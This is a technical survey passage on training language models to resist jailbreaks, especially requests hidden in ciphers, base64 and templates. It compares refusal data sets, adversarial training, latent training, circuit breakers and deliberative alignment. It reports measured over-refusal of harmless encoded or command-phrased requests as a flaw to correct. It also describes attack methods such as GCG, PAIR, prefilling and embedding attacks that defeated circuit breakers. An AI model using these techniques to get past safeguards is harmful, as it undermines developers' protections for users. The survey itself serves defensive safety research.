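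Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear, and was about as safe as refusal training on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal received the lowest score on that scale, so some of the gain comes from how they defined helpfulness.

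Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's rules rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They also found the new model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI's released models showed a larger difference, but those models differed in much more than their safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

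The method suits encoded requests, although none of these experiments focused on them. A developer who judges the output doesn't have to work out why someone wrote in base64, but the safety scorer must be able to read the answer. If the model answers in a cipher that the scorer can't decode, a harmful answer could get the top safety score, and training would reward the model for encoding it. The fourth rule would prevent this, or the developer could decode every answer before scoring it.

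For most uses, the best target behaviour is to decode the request, judge what the answer would provide, and help as far as is safe. A developer can add the plain-language rule for dangerous subjects, where few people have a good reason to want the answer in cipher.

### Why the harmless half matters

Suppose a developer adds 1,000 harmful requests in base64 to the training data, each paired with a refusal, but no harmless ones. The model can fit these examples perfectly by learning to refuse anything in base64, without decoding it.

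Broomfield and colleagues compared harmful requests that had the same meaning but were sent either as a single message or spread over several. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread over several messages, and 8.3% worked only as a single message.

They then tested whether the models wrongly refused harmless requests, using 90 instructions such as drafting a thank-you letter. They put each instruction into two unusual image formats, one that split up a phrase and another that replaced words with a colour code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69.44% of these 180 inputs, GPT-4o mini refused 64.44%, and GPT-4o refused only 12.78%. Attacks in these formats succeeded less often against Claude (13%) than against GPT-4o (44%), but much of that advantage may have come from Claude refusing the format itself.

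The researchers suggest that such formats appear more often in safety training than in the rest of the training data. This is plausible, but they couldn't check it because the developers don't publish their data. Their automatic grader also gave refusals and failures to decode the same score, so the 69.44% may include some instructions that Claude couldn't decode.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a harm detector. The detector learned from plain harmful text and then flagged 78% of harmless prompts inside a jailbreak template. After harmless prompts in the same template were added to its training data, it flagged none of them and still caught all the harmful ones. The same remedy applies to a model that refuses harmless requests because of the template, though its refusals may not respond as neatly.

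Harmless training examples also need the wording that surrounds encoded text in harmful ones, such as an instruction to decode. Otherwise, the model can learn to refuse in response to that wording alone. When Zhang and colleagues put harmless plain-text requests in a template that labelled them as encoded, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 10% to 83%.

### Building the data set

STAR-1, a public safety data set for reasoning models, shows how a developer can collect the requests and how few may be enough. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) started with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each request along with the relevant safety rules and had it write out its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o then scored the results for safety, sound reasoning and use of the right rules, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three. Finally,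 the researchers removed examples from over-represented sources and topics until 1,000 remained.

To reduce over-refusal, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the harmful requests into harmless ones with a similar structure, and 915 of these remained after filtering. The similarity matters because a model could otherwise learn to refuse a topic. For example, if every question about chemicals in the data is harmful and every harmless question is about cooking, the model could learn when to refuse from the topic alone.

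After the 915 harmless examples were added, two models answered an average of 78.1% of safe but alarming-sounding questions, up from 68.9%, but their average safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Models trained on both the harmful and harmless examples still refused too many safe questions. In *SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model answered 94.4% of such questions before this training and 77.2% afterwards. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a STAR-1 version of a similar model refused 36.4% of them, compared with 1.6% for the original model. A ratio of about one to one is therefore a starting point, and the developer may need more harmless examples than harmful ones.

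The next step is to check which encodings the model can read. The check should use harmless text, because a low score on harmful text could mean either that the model can't decode it or that it refuses to. Zhang and colleagues found that none of their four small models could read base64, although all four could read text with look-alike letters. Training on an encoding the model can't read won't teach it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the developer can train it to reply that it can't read the text.

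The developer then applies the same encodings and templates to both halves, in the same proportions, and keeps a plain copy of every request. The developer can also use the plain copy to get the target answer, whether that is a refusal or help.

Broomfield and colleagues used a similar idea without training. They had GPT-4o rewrite each unusual input in plain English and then respond to the rewritten version. If it refused, the user got the refusal; otherwise, the model answered the original input. On the two formats that had worked best against GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose from 13% to 17%. The procedure needs extra model calls for every request, which training could avoid.

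Last, the developer mixes in ordinary data so that the model keeps its other abilities. Some of this data should be encoded too. Otherwise half the encoded text in the mixture would be harmful, compared with almost none of the plain text, and the model could still learn to treat encoding as a warning sign.

General training against over-refusal helps but may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an open model whose developers added harmless requests to its training data to reduce over-refusal. Between the first and last stages of post-training, the model's refusals of harmless plain requests fell from 45% to 16%. When harmless requests were written with look-alike letters, refusals fell from 79% to 48%, which was still three times the final rate for plain requests.

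### An example of a split

Before training, the developer should also set aside a whole family of encodings for testing, not just individual encodings. A model trained on a Caesar cipher with a shift of three may cope with a shift of seven because the two work in almost the same way, so testing it on the second wouldn't show whether it has learned anything broader.

A developer might start with 1,000 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless one, and assign 800 pairs to training and 200 to testing. Each pair is kept together so that no test request has a close match in the training data. The training data uses four encodings from three families.

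| Form of the text | Family | 800 training pairs | 200 test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | None | Yes | Yes |
| Caesar cipher, shift of three | Substitution | Yes | Yes |
| Atbash | Substitution | Yes | Yes |
| Base64 | Packing data into characters | Yes | Yes |
| Look-alike letters | Look-alikes | Yes | Yes |
| Caesar cipher, shift of seven | Substitution | No | Yes |
| Letters reversed within each word | Transposition | No | Yes |

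This gives 8,000 training examples (1,600 requests in five forms) and 2,800 test prompts (400 requests in seven forms). The shift of seven is the unseen variant, and reversal is the unseen family because it rearranges letters without replacing any. For example, it turns "The library opens at nine" into "ehT yrarbil snepo ta enin".

Of the 8,000 training examples, 4,000 end in a refusal. If the developer wants refusals to make up 5% of all the training data, the rule of thumb for ordinary refusal training, the mixture needs another 72,000 ordinary examples. The share of refusals among the encoded examples also needs to be lowered, since 3,200 of those 6,400 examples are refusals. Making 9,600 of the ordinary examples harmless encoded tasks, such as decoding a configuration string, would lower that share to a fifth.

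The model's failures on these tests suggest what it has learned. If it handles the shift of seven but answers harmful requests in reversed text, it has probably learned little beyond substitution. If it refuses harmful and harmless reversed requests equally often, the harm gap is zero and the model may only have learned to refuse odd text.

The developer should decide which encodings belong to each family before looking at any results, because the boundaries can be unclear. Maskey and colleagues list Morse code separately from substitution ciphers, but it also replaces each letter with a fixed symbol. If Morse code is in the training data, a good result on an "unseen" substitution cipher is weaker evidence that the model generalises. If the developer starts from a chat model that has already had safety training, that training may also have included the encodings held back for the test.

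## Adversarial training on prompts and on internal activations

In the data set described above, the developer writes every example before training starts. Adversarial training also searches for new attacks during training. Each step finds a change to the prompt or the internal activations that makes the current model give harmful help, then trains the model to stay safe despite that change. Researchers developed the main methods in 2024 on small open models, to defend against jailbreaks in general rather than encodings in particular.

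### The min-max objective

Each harmful training example has three parts: a harmful request x, a safe answer y (usually a refusal) and a harmful answer ŷ. The inner search solves

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\;\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

Here δ is a change to the request, T(x) is the set of changes the search may try, and p is the probability that the model, with weights θ, assigns to an answer. The result, δ*, is the permitted change that makes the harmful answer most likely. The outer update then adjusts the weights:

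$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^{*})+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{*})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\big[-\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big]$$

The first term, the toward loss, falls as the safe answer becomes more likely under attack. The second, the away loss, falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The last term, the utility loss, covers ordinary requests u with good answers v and no attack. Without it, a model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) write the objective in essentially this form in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, and most of the methods below are variations on it.

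The amount of computation depends mainly on T(x). Suppose the search may add 20 tokens to the end of a request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible endings. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so the search can't improve an ending by small steps and has to guess replacements and run the model on each one. The standard method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), shortlists replacements using the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change would affect the output. GCG still took about 20 minutes on a powerful GPU to find one prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model.

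Inside the model, every token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, and these numbers can change by any amount. One backward pass through the model gives the direction in which to change them all at once. Xhonneux and colleagues needed ten forward and ten backward passes to find a harmful change this way, while the word search they compared it with needed 2,565 forward and five backward passes. But the altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any words, so no user could type them. Researchers have to test whether resistance to them carries over to real text.

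### Training on searched prompts

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced a set of 510 harmful tasks for comparing attacks, along with a training method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). Running a full GCG search for every update would take far too long, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them gradually as the model changes. Each update has four steps:

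1. Pick eight prompts from the pool at random.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, against the current model.
3. Compute the toward and away losses on the new prompts, and an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the sum of the three.

Every 50 updates, the algorithm resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. R2D2 uses a slightly different away loss from the one above, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer. Training Mistral 7B for 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

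GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with about 31% against Meta's Llama 2 chat models, the most resistant of the others. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a developer may need to train against several different attacks. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of ten, the adversarially trained model got 6.0, while Mistral's own chat version got 6.5.

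R2D2 did worse in later tests. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that PAIR succeeded against it 59.9% of the time, and that attacks in which the attacker wrote the first words of the model's answer succeeded 46.9% of the time. They also scored Mistral's chat version at 7.6 on MT-Bench, which makes the loss in quality look about three times as large.

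Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 had also partly learned to refuse requests for being phrased as commands, because most of HarmBench's training requests are commands. The model refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the request began with "Could you please". The politer wording also got it to comply with harmful requests. Standard knowledge tests didn't detect this problem because they don't use the chat format, where the refusals occurred.

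Word search has remained in use, partly because it may need less effort than R2D2's cost suggests. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied how long the added text has to be during training. They proved a bound on a model's error under attack that depends on

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

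where M is the length of the added text in the attack and in training. Doubling the attack's length raises this ratio by 41%, and doubling the training length halves it. To resist an attack of length M, then, training needs lengths that grow only with the square root of M.

The proof concerns linear transformers, which are heavily simplified language models, learning to fit straight-line relationships from examples. Experiments on five real models were consistent with it. Training on attacks with 20 added tokens cut the success rate of attacks with up to 120 added tokens by at least 30% in every case. All these attacks leave the harmful request in plain language and add text after it, so the results show how resistance extends to longer attacks of the same kind, but not whether it extends to a request rewritten in a cipher.

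### Moving the search into the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues proposed continuous adversarial training (CAT), which uses the objective above but lets δ change the embeddings. The search can move each token's embedding by at most ε, which they set to 5–10% of the length of an average embedding. They almost stop reducing each safety loss once it falls below a cut-off, so that training doesn't push it too far.

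A second version, CAPO, uses a preference-training loss instead. This loss rewards the model for preferring the safe answer under attack and penalises it for drifting far from the original model, so CAPO needs no separate set of harmless conversations.

The researchers trained four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked them with GCG, PAIR and a third method that evolves readable prompts. On Zephyr 7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. PAIR still had a high success rate on two of the four models after CAT. No attack worked on Phi-3-mini after CAPO, but the researchers used only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

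The attack was clearly responsible for the gain, since the same fine-tuning without it gave no extra resistance. MT-Bench scores fell by about one point after CAT, and the CAT models refused far fewer harmless commands than R2D2 did. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that R2D2 needed at least 299 times as many passes through the model as the new methods did.

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) retested CAT on six models, each of which took under 17 minutes to train. They measured answer quality by how often another model rated the trained models' answers above those of an older OpenAI model.

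| Model | GCG success, before and after CAT | PAIR success, before and after | Answers preferred, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
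| Gemma 2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

The resistance held up, but quality fell much more than the 2024 tests suggested, and Mistral became fairly poor at ordinary work.

Fu and Wang also offered the first theory of why training on altered embeddings helps against altered words. They again used linear transformers that predict a number from N worked examples. Training shifts the examples' embeddings by up to ε, and the attack shifts the last M examples themselves by up to ρ. They proved that the error under attack, R, satisfies

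$$R\le O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in each direction, and σ_min is the smallest. Training with a larger ε increases the denominator and lowers the bound. Intuitively, a limited change to the input causes a limited change to the embeddings, and training has already covered changes of that size.

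The theorem gives an upper bound on the error, but that bound can fall without the error itself falling. It also covers only attacks of limited size. As ρ grows, the bound becomes too high to be useful, so the theorem gives no reason to expect protection against a complete rewriting of the request.

The formula also suggests that an embedding matrix should stretch inputs fairly evenly, so Fu and Wang modified CAT to penalize uneven stretching. Vicuna's preference rate after training rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, and Mistral's from 15.8% to 29.1%, with only slightly weaker resistance to most attacks. The rate fell for the other four models. The two gains are hard to attribute to the penalty, because the new version also cut the weight of the safety loss to a fifth of its value in CAT, and changing the size of the penalty made little consistent difference.

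*MixAT* (2025) combines the two kinds of search, training on both attack prompts and altered embeddings.

### Perturbing the deeper layers

Embeddings are only the first step in a model's processing. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the search further in, to the activations between layers. If f stands for the layers before the change and g for those after it, the search solves

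$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big)$$

The loss L is low when the model is likely to give the harmful answer ŷ. The update then applies the toward and away losses with δ* applied to the activations. The researchers changed only the activations at the request's tokens, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate limit on the change at each layer. They expected deeper layers to represent ideas more than wording, so one change there might have the same effect as many different prompts.

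Their main version changed both embeddings and deeper activations. On Llama 3 8B, it cut the success rate of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%, of PAIR from 8.9% to 3.3%, and of prefilling attacks, which write the start of the model's answer, from 48.8% to 6.8%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data cut GCG's success rate to 3.9% and that of prefilling attacks to 13.5%, so the search accounts for only part of the improvement. The experiment did not include a version of Llama 3 trained with only the embeddings altered, so the contribution of the deeper changes is unknown.

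The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Llama 2 trained this way answered 96.2% of such requests, compared with 93.8% for R2D2 and 97.6% for the original model. Training took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. GPU hours are the better measure of computing time because a GPU can run many passes in parallel.

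Researchers still use latent adversarial training, mostly as a baseline for newer methods. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used it this way, with 16 search steps at each of 500 updates. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combined it with circuit breakers to test whether safeguards survive when someone retrains an open model.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues dropped the inner search. They argue that attackers can find endless prompts, but all of them have to lead the model to the same kind of harmful output. Training should therefore disrupt the activations behind that output, whatever prompt produced them.

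Their method, representation rerouting, starts with two copies of a model and trains only one. It uses a set of harmful texts and a set of texts on which the model should behave as before. For models that already refuse well, the researchers removed the harmful requests and kept only the harmful answers, because the requests would have triggered a refusal rather than the activations they wanted to disrupt. The two losses are

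$$\mathcal{L}_s=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_r=\lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x_r)-h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\rVert_2$$

where h stands for the activations of the original or the new copy, x_s is a harmful text and x_r one to leave alone. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so training stops once the new activations on harmful text no longer resemble the old ones. The second loss keeps activations on other text close to the original. Training puts most weight on the first loss at the start, and equal weight on both by the end.

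The whole process took 150 updates and 20 minutes on one A100. Averaged over ten tests, one of them with no attack, Mistral 7B's rate of harmful help fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for R2D2. Llama 3 8B's rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and MT-Bench scores changed little.

The new models refused more harmless requests, though. On 500 harmless requests from real ChatGPT users, Mistral's refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% and Llama 3's from 2.2% to 6.2%. R2D2 refused 10.6%. These counts include incoherent replies, which a model can give when the training disrupts its activations partway through an answer. The method also worked best on the kinds of harm in its training set, so a developer still has to include every kind the model should resist.

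Researchers have rarely compared training a model with monitoring its activations on equal terms. Zou and colleagues did so by testing circuit breakers against a linear probe built from the same data, and training did somewhat better. When both methods refused harmless requests at about the same rate, Mistral gave harmful help an average of 19.0% of the time with the probe and 11.2% with circuit breakers, while Llama 3 did so 9.0% and 3.1% of the time. A slightly larger probe closed much of the gap. However, none of the attackers knew about the probe, and it would probably do worse against attackers who did.

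Zou and colleagues' strongest claim for circuit breakers was that they resisted even attackers who could edit a model's embeddings. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon disproved this by making a few simple changes to the attack, after which it succeeded every time. Only someone with the model's weights can carry out this attack, so the result matters most for open models. But circuit breakers remained a strong defence against written prompts for long enough that researchers used them as the starting point for the next method.

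### An attacker and a defender trained in turns

All the methods so far use a search that somebody designed in advance. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, trained a language model to do the searching. (This is a different Wang from the one behind STAR-1.) They began by having GPT-4o extract strategies from ten papers on jailbreaks, including papers on ciphers, program code and pictures made of text characters. The attacker was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, and the first defender was a model with circuit breakers. Each round went as follows:

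1. The attacker studies its failed attempts on a harmful goal and proposes new strategies and prompts.
2. The defender answers, and two judge models decide whether each answer is harmful.
3. The researchers fine-tune the attacker on its successes, once halfway through and once at the end. They stop when it has achieved 95% of the goals or has gone through the loop five times.
4. They then train the defender to refuse the prompts that worked, mixing in 20,000 harmless conversations and some safe questions that sound alarming.

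In the last step they always retrained the original defender, because stacking rounds of training could have made it forget what it had learned.

After the first round, the attacker succeeded on 73% of goals against the model with circuit breakers and 57% against a model with latent adversarial training, which it had never practised on. Both rates are far higher than those in the 2024 papers, but they aren't directly comparable because the attacker had eight attempts at each goal in these tests. After the second round, the attacker's success rate against the updated defender was 7%. That figure measures resistance to this attacker, and a different attacker might find new weaknesses.

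In the first round, the attacker relied most on fiction and role play. In the second, these made up under 5% of its successes, and its main strategies were technical language, neutral wording and indirect questions. Ciphers and code were among its starting strategies, but neither was a leading category in either round. Training an attacker to succeed leads it to use whatever works most easily, and plain rewording evidently worked. A developer who wants this method to produce encoded requests would probably have to reward the attacker for using them.

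### Does a small change cover an encoding?

Continuous and latent adversarial training both search for attacks within a small distance of the plain request. Encoding a request changes nearly every token, so the encoded version may lie far outside the region that training covered.

The numbers support this objection for embeddings. Two token embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are about 1.4 times that length apart. The search in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments could move each embedding by at most 0.05 to 0.1 times that length, so swapping one such token for the other would require a move 14 to 28 times the limit. The search also keeps the number of tokens fixed. A sentence in base64 usually has many more tokens than the original, and in that case the search could not reach it at any value of ε.

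This doesn't prove that the training fails on encodings. PAIR rewrites whole requests, which also takes them outside the region CAT searched during training, yet CAT still cut PAIR's success rate on all six of Fu and Wang's models. Training can therefore have effects well beyond the changes it searched. But a reworded request is still in ordinary language, so the model may recognise its meaning in much the same way as before, whereas with a cipher it has to recover the meaning first.

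Some methods avoid the objection in principle, though each depends on an assumption.

| Method | What it trains on | How it could cover an encoded request |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Plain requests with added text | Only if resistance carries over from a different kind of attack |
| Continuous training | Small changes to the embeddings of plain requests | Only if resistance carries over well beyond those changes |
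| Latent training | Limited changes to deeper activations | If the model has decoded the request by those layers, and the result resembles the plain version |
| Circuit breakers | Activations on harmful text | If the answer is in plain language, or its activations resemble those of a plain answer |
| Attacker and defender in turns | Any prompt the attacker writes | If the attacker uses encodings, and for encodings it hasn't used, if resistance carries over |

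The assumption about latent training may not hold for difficult encodings. The search changed activations only where the model reads the prompt, but a model that decodes a message piece by piece as it writes may never have the whole request in its activations at that point. The argument for circuit breakers is stronger when only the request is encoded, because the answer then looks like the text used to train them. It is weaker when the answer is encoded too, which is also the case where base64 worked best against GPT-4 in 2023.

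Direct evidence is scarce, and some of it goes against these arguments. Zou and colleagues translated harmful requests into six languages, which also changes nearly every token. On Mistral, this attack succeeded 34.1% of the time against the original model, 7.3% with circuit breakers and 4.7% with R2D2. R2D2 did best, although the argument for it is the weakest and its search only added text to the end of requests. Its general readiness to refuse may explain part of this result. Models also handle foreign languages far better than ciphers, so the result may not apply to ciphers.

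In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later tested circuit breakers against several kinds of disguise. The table gives the relative fall in attack success, so 100% means the attack stopped working altogether.

| Disguise | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 60% | 100% |
| Program code | 80% | 29% |
| Reversed text | 71% | 77% |
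| Translation | 86% | 78% |

Circuit breakers helped in every case, so the training does reach beyond plain requests. But the results were uneven, which suggests that the effect depends on the prompt. The cipher attack still succeeded about 27% of the time on Mistral, and the code attack about 41% of the time on Llama. One possible reason is that a model may write its answer to a code-style prompt as part of a program, which doesn't look much like the harmful text in the training set. Xu and colleagues checked for side effects on ordinary maths and logic problems but not on harmless requests in the same disguises, so some of the improvement could come from models becoming worse at reading the disguise.

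A developer could also have the algorithm search for small changes around the encoded copies already in the training data, instead of around the plain request, with little extra computation per example. None of the experiments above tried this. It would strengthen the model's resistance near the encodings the developer chose, but it couldn't cover every possible encoding. Maskey and colleagues point to attacks that use a new random code for each attempt, and rearranging the 26 letters of the alphabet alone gives about 4 × 10²⁶ possible ciphers.

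## Training the model to decode, reason and then decide

No training set can cover every possible cipher, but a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, may not need that coverage. If it starts by writing an encoded request in plain English, the request is then in the form that its safety training covers. That would close the gap that Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation. It would also avoid a weakness of latent training, because a model that has written down the whole message doesn't have to hold it in its activations.

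In safety reasoning, a model works out what a request asks for and checks it against rules before answering. This can fail if the model decodes the message wrongly, decodes it correctly but misses the harm, or recognises the harm and helps anyway.

Models often comply with requests they recognise as harmful. Zhou and colleagues, who developed a training method called SafeKey, examined 60 responses to harmful requests from two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models and found that every response began by restating the request. They then collected 148 restatements from successful jailbreaks of a safety-trained model and had the same model judge each request from the restatement alone. It classified 80.4% of them as unsafe, so the restatements it wrote before complying usually contained enough information for it to recognise the danger. However, all 148 requests were harmful, so a model that classified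 everything as unsafe would have scored 100%. The attacks also weren't built around ciphers, so the result doesn't show how well models judge text they have had to decode.

### OpenAI's example in ROT13

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes a worked example with o1, the company's first reasoning model. A user asked, in ROT13, how to take payments for an adult website without the police being able to trace them. The prompt also included instructions in plain English to answer in ordinary text and not to show the decoded message.

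OpenAI published a shortened version of o1's reasoning. The model decodes the message letter by letter into English. It notes that running such a site may be legal, but that wanting to hide from the police suggests something illegal. It then checks OpenAI's rules, which forbid helping people break the law. It considers how it could still follow the user's instructions to answer, then concludes that the encoding was probably a trick to get past the rules. It refuses in one sentence and doesn't reveal the decoded text.

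The model refuses because of what the message asks for, and the ROT13 only adds to the suspicion. A developer would want this "decode, judge, then answer or decline" behaviour for most encoded text. Writing the letters out one at a time also lets the model work through a cipher that GPT-4 could not follow reliably in 2023. This helps attackers too, because a model that can handle harder ciphers will understand more disguised requests, including those it fails to decline.

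OpenAI chose this example, so it shows that o1 could behave this way but not how often it did. OpenAI did not pair it with a harmless ROT13 request, so it also does not show whether o1 would have answered one.

### How deliberative alignment works

The method behind the example is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* defines as teaching models to "explicitly reason through safety specifications before producing an answer". OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 and used it for its o-series of reasoning models. The procedure runs as follows:

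1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Take prompts labelled by safety category. Show the model each prompt together with the written rules for its category, and have it produce reasoning and an answer.
3. Have a judge model that can see the rules score the results, and discard the poor ones.
4. Delete the rules from the saved prompts, and fine-tune the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers that remain.
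5. Continue with reinforcement learning. The judge still sees the rules when it scores the model's answers.

Deleting the rules in step 4 is what makes the model learn them. If s is the text of the rules, x the prompt, c the reasoning and y the answer, the examples come from

$$(c,y)\sim\pi_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot\mid s,x)$$

and fine-tuning minimises

$$-\log\pi_\theta(c,y\mid x)$$

The rules appear in the first expression but not in the second. To make the saved reasoning probable without seeing them, the model has to learn the rules and when they apply. Ordinary refusal training uses the same loss without c, so it rewards the model for refusing but not for working out why.

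OpenAI contrasts deliberative alignment with reinforcement learning from human feedback and with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of replacing some human feedback with feedback from a model guided by written principles. In both, the rules serve only to label or rank answers, and the trained model has to infer the rules from the results. Deliberative alignment also needs no human-written answers, so a developer can produce more examples cheaply.

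The procedure suits encoded requests as long as the developer keeps the plain copies, which show which rules to attach to each prompt.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests. Since o1 differs from those models in much more than its safety training, the comparison doesn't show how much deliberative alignment contributed. OpenAI also reports good results on prompts outside the training data, including encoded ones.

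OpenAI's safe-completion training, which followed in 2025, kept the fine-tuning stage and changed the reward. Researchers outside OpenAI couldn't copy the original method exactly, because OpenAI's data is private and the reinforcement learning is expensive. Most have dropped the reinforcement learning and fine-tuned a small model on reasoning written by a larger one.

### Why plain refusals teach shortcuts

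In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked why refusal training fails on unfamiliar attacks. The model might lack the knowledge needed to understand these attacks, or it might have that knowledge but fail to use it.

They gave the Llama 3.1 8B base model ordinary refusal training on 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 harmless ones. Plain harmful requests then succeeded only 3.5% of the time, but prompts that wrapped the request in persuasive arguments succeeded 92% of the time. When they sampled 64 answers to each persuasion prompt and counted the attack as blocked if any answer was safe, its success rate fell to 32%. They concluded that the model has the knowledge it needs to answer safely, but refusal training doesn't reliably teach it to use that knowledge.

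At least one refusal in 64 tries is weaker evidence that a model understands the request than it looks. A model that refused at random 4% of the time would have about a 93% chance of refusing at least once.

Their explanation of what goes wrong is more convincing. A stock refusal is so easy to learn that the model can get it right by matching surface features of the training requests. They express this with an informal version of a classic bound from work on moving a model from one kind of data to another:

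$$\epsilon_{\text{test}}\le\epsilon_{\text{train}}+d(p_{\text{train}},p_{\text{test}})+\lambda$$

Here ε is the model's error, in this case its attack success rate, d measures how differently the model represents training requests and test attacks internally, and λ is error that no training would remove. Refusal training makes the first term small but can leave d large. When the researchers plotted activations from a middle layer, plain harmful requests were separate from harmless ones, but unfamiliar attacks were mixed in with the harmless ones. In models with latent adversarial training or circuit breakers, the attacks were also separate from the harmless requests.

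The effect of adding data fits this account. Going from 800 harmful examples to 5,000 lowered the 8B model's error on plain harmful requests, from 7.5% to 3.5%. But jailbreak templates that people had shared online then succeeded 45.5% of the time, up from 31.5%. More refusals had made the model better at recognising the kind of request it trained on and worse at recognising some others. (It did improve on requests reworded in the past tense.)

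### Safety Reasoning with Guidelines

Their remedy, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines (SRG), resembles deliberative alignment, but its guidelines describe how to reason rather than what is allowed. GPT-4o received each harmful request with instructions to reason in several steps, reflect on its progress and score the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1. Before answering, it had to check its lowest score and refuse if that score was low. One model then checked that the reasoning followed the guidelines, and another checked that the answer was a refusal. The researchers removed the guidelines from the examples that passed and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on them. The trained models' reasoning is hidden from users.

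The table compares SRG with ordinary refusal training on the same requests. The models had trained on plain requests but on none of the attacks.

| Attack | 8B, refusals only | 8B, SRG | 70B, refusals only | 70B, SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Templates shared online | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Self Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
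| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| PAIR | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

A Self Cipher prompt describes the conversation as being in cipher, but its text is in ordinary language. The 0% success rate in the Self Cipher row therefore shows that this pretence no longer works on the model. It doesn't show that the model can decode a real cipher and judge the request inside it.

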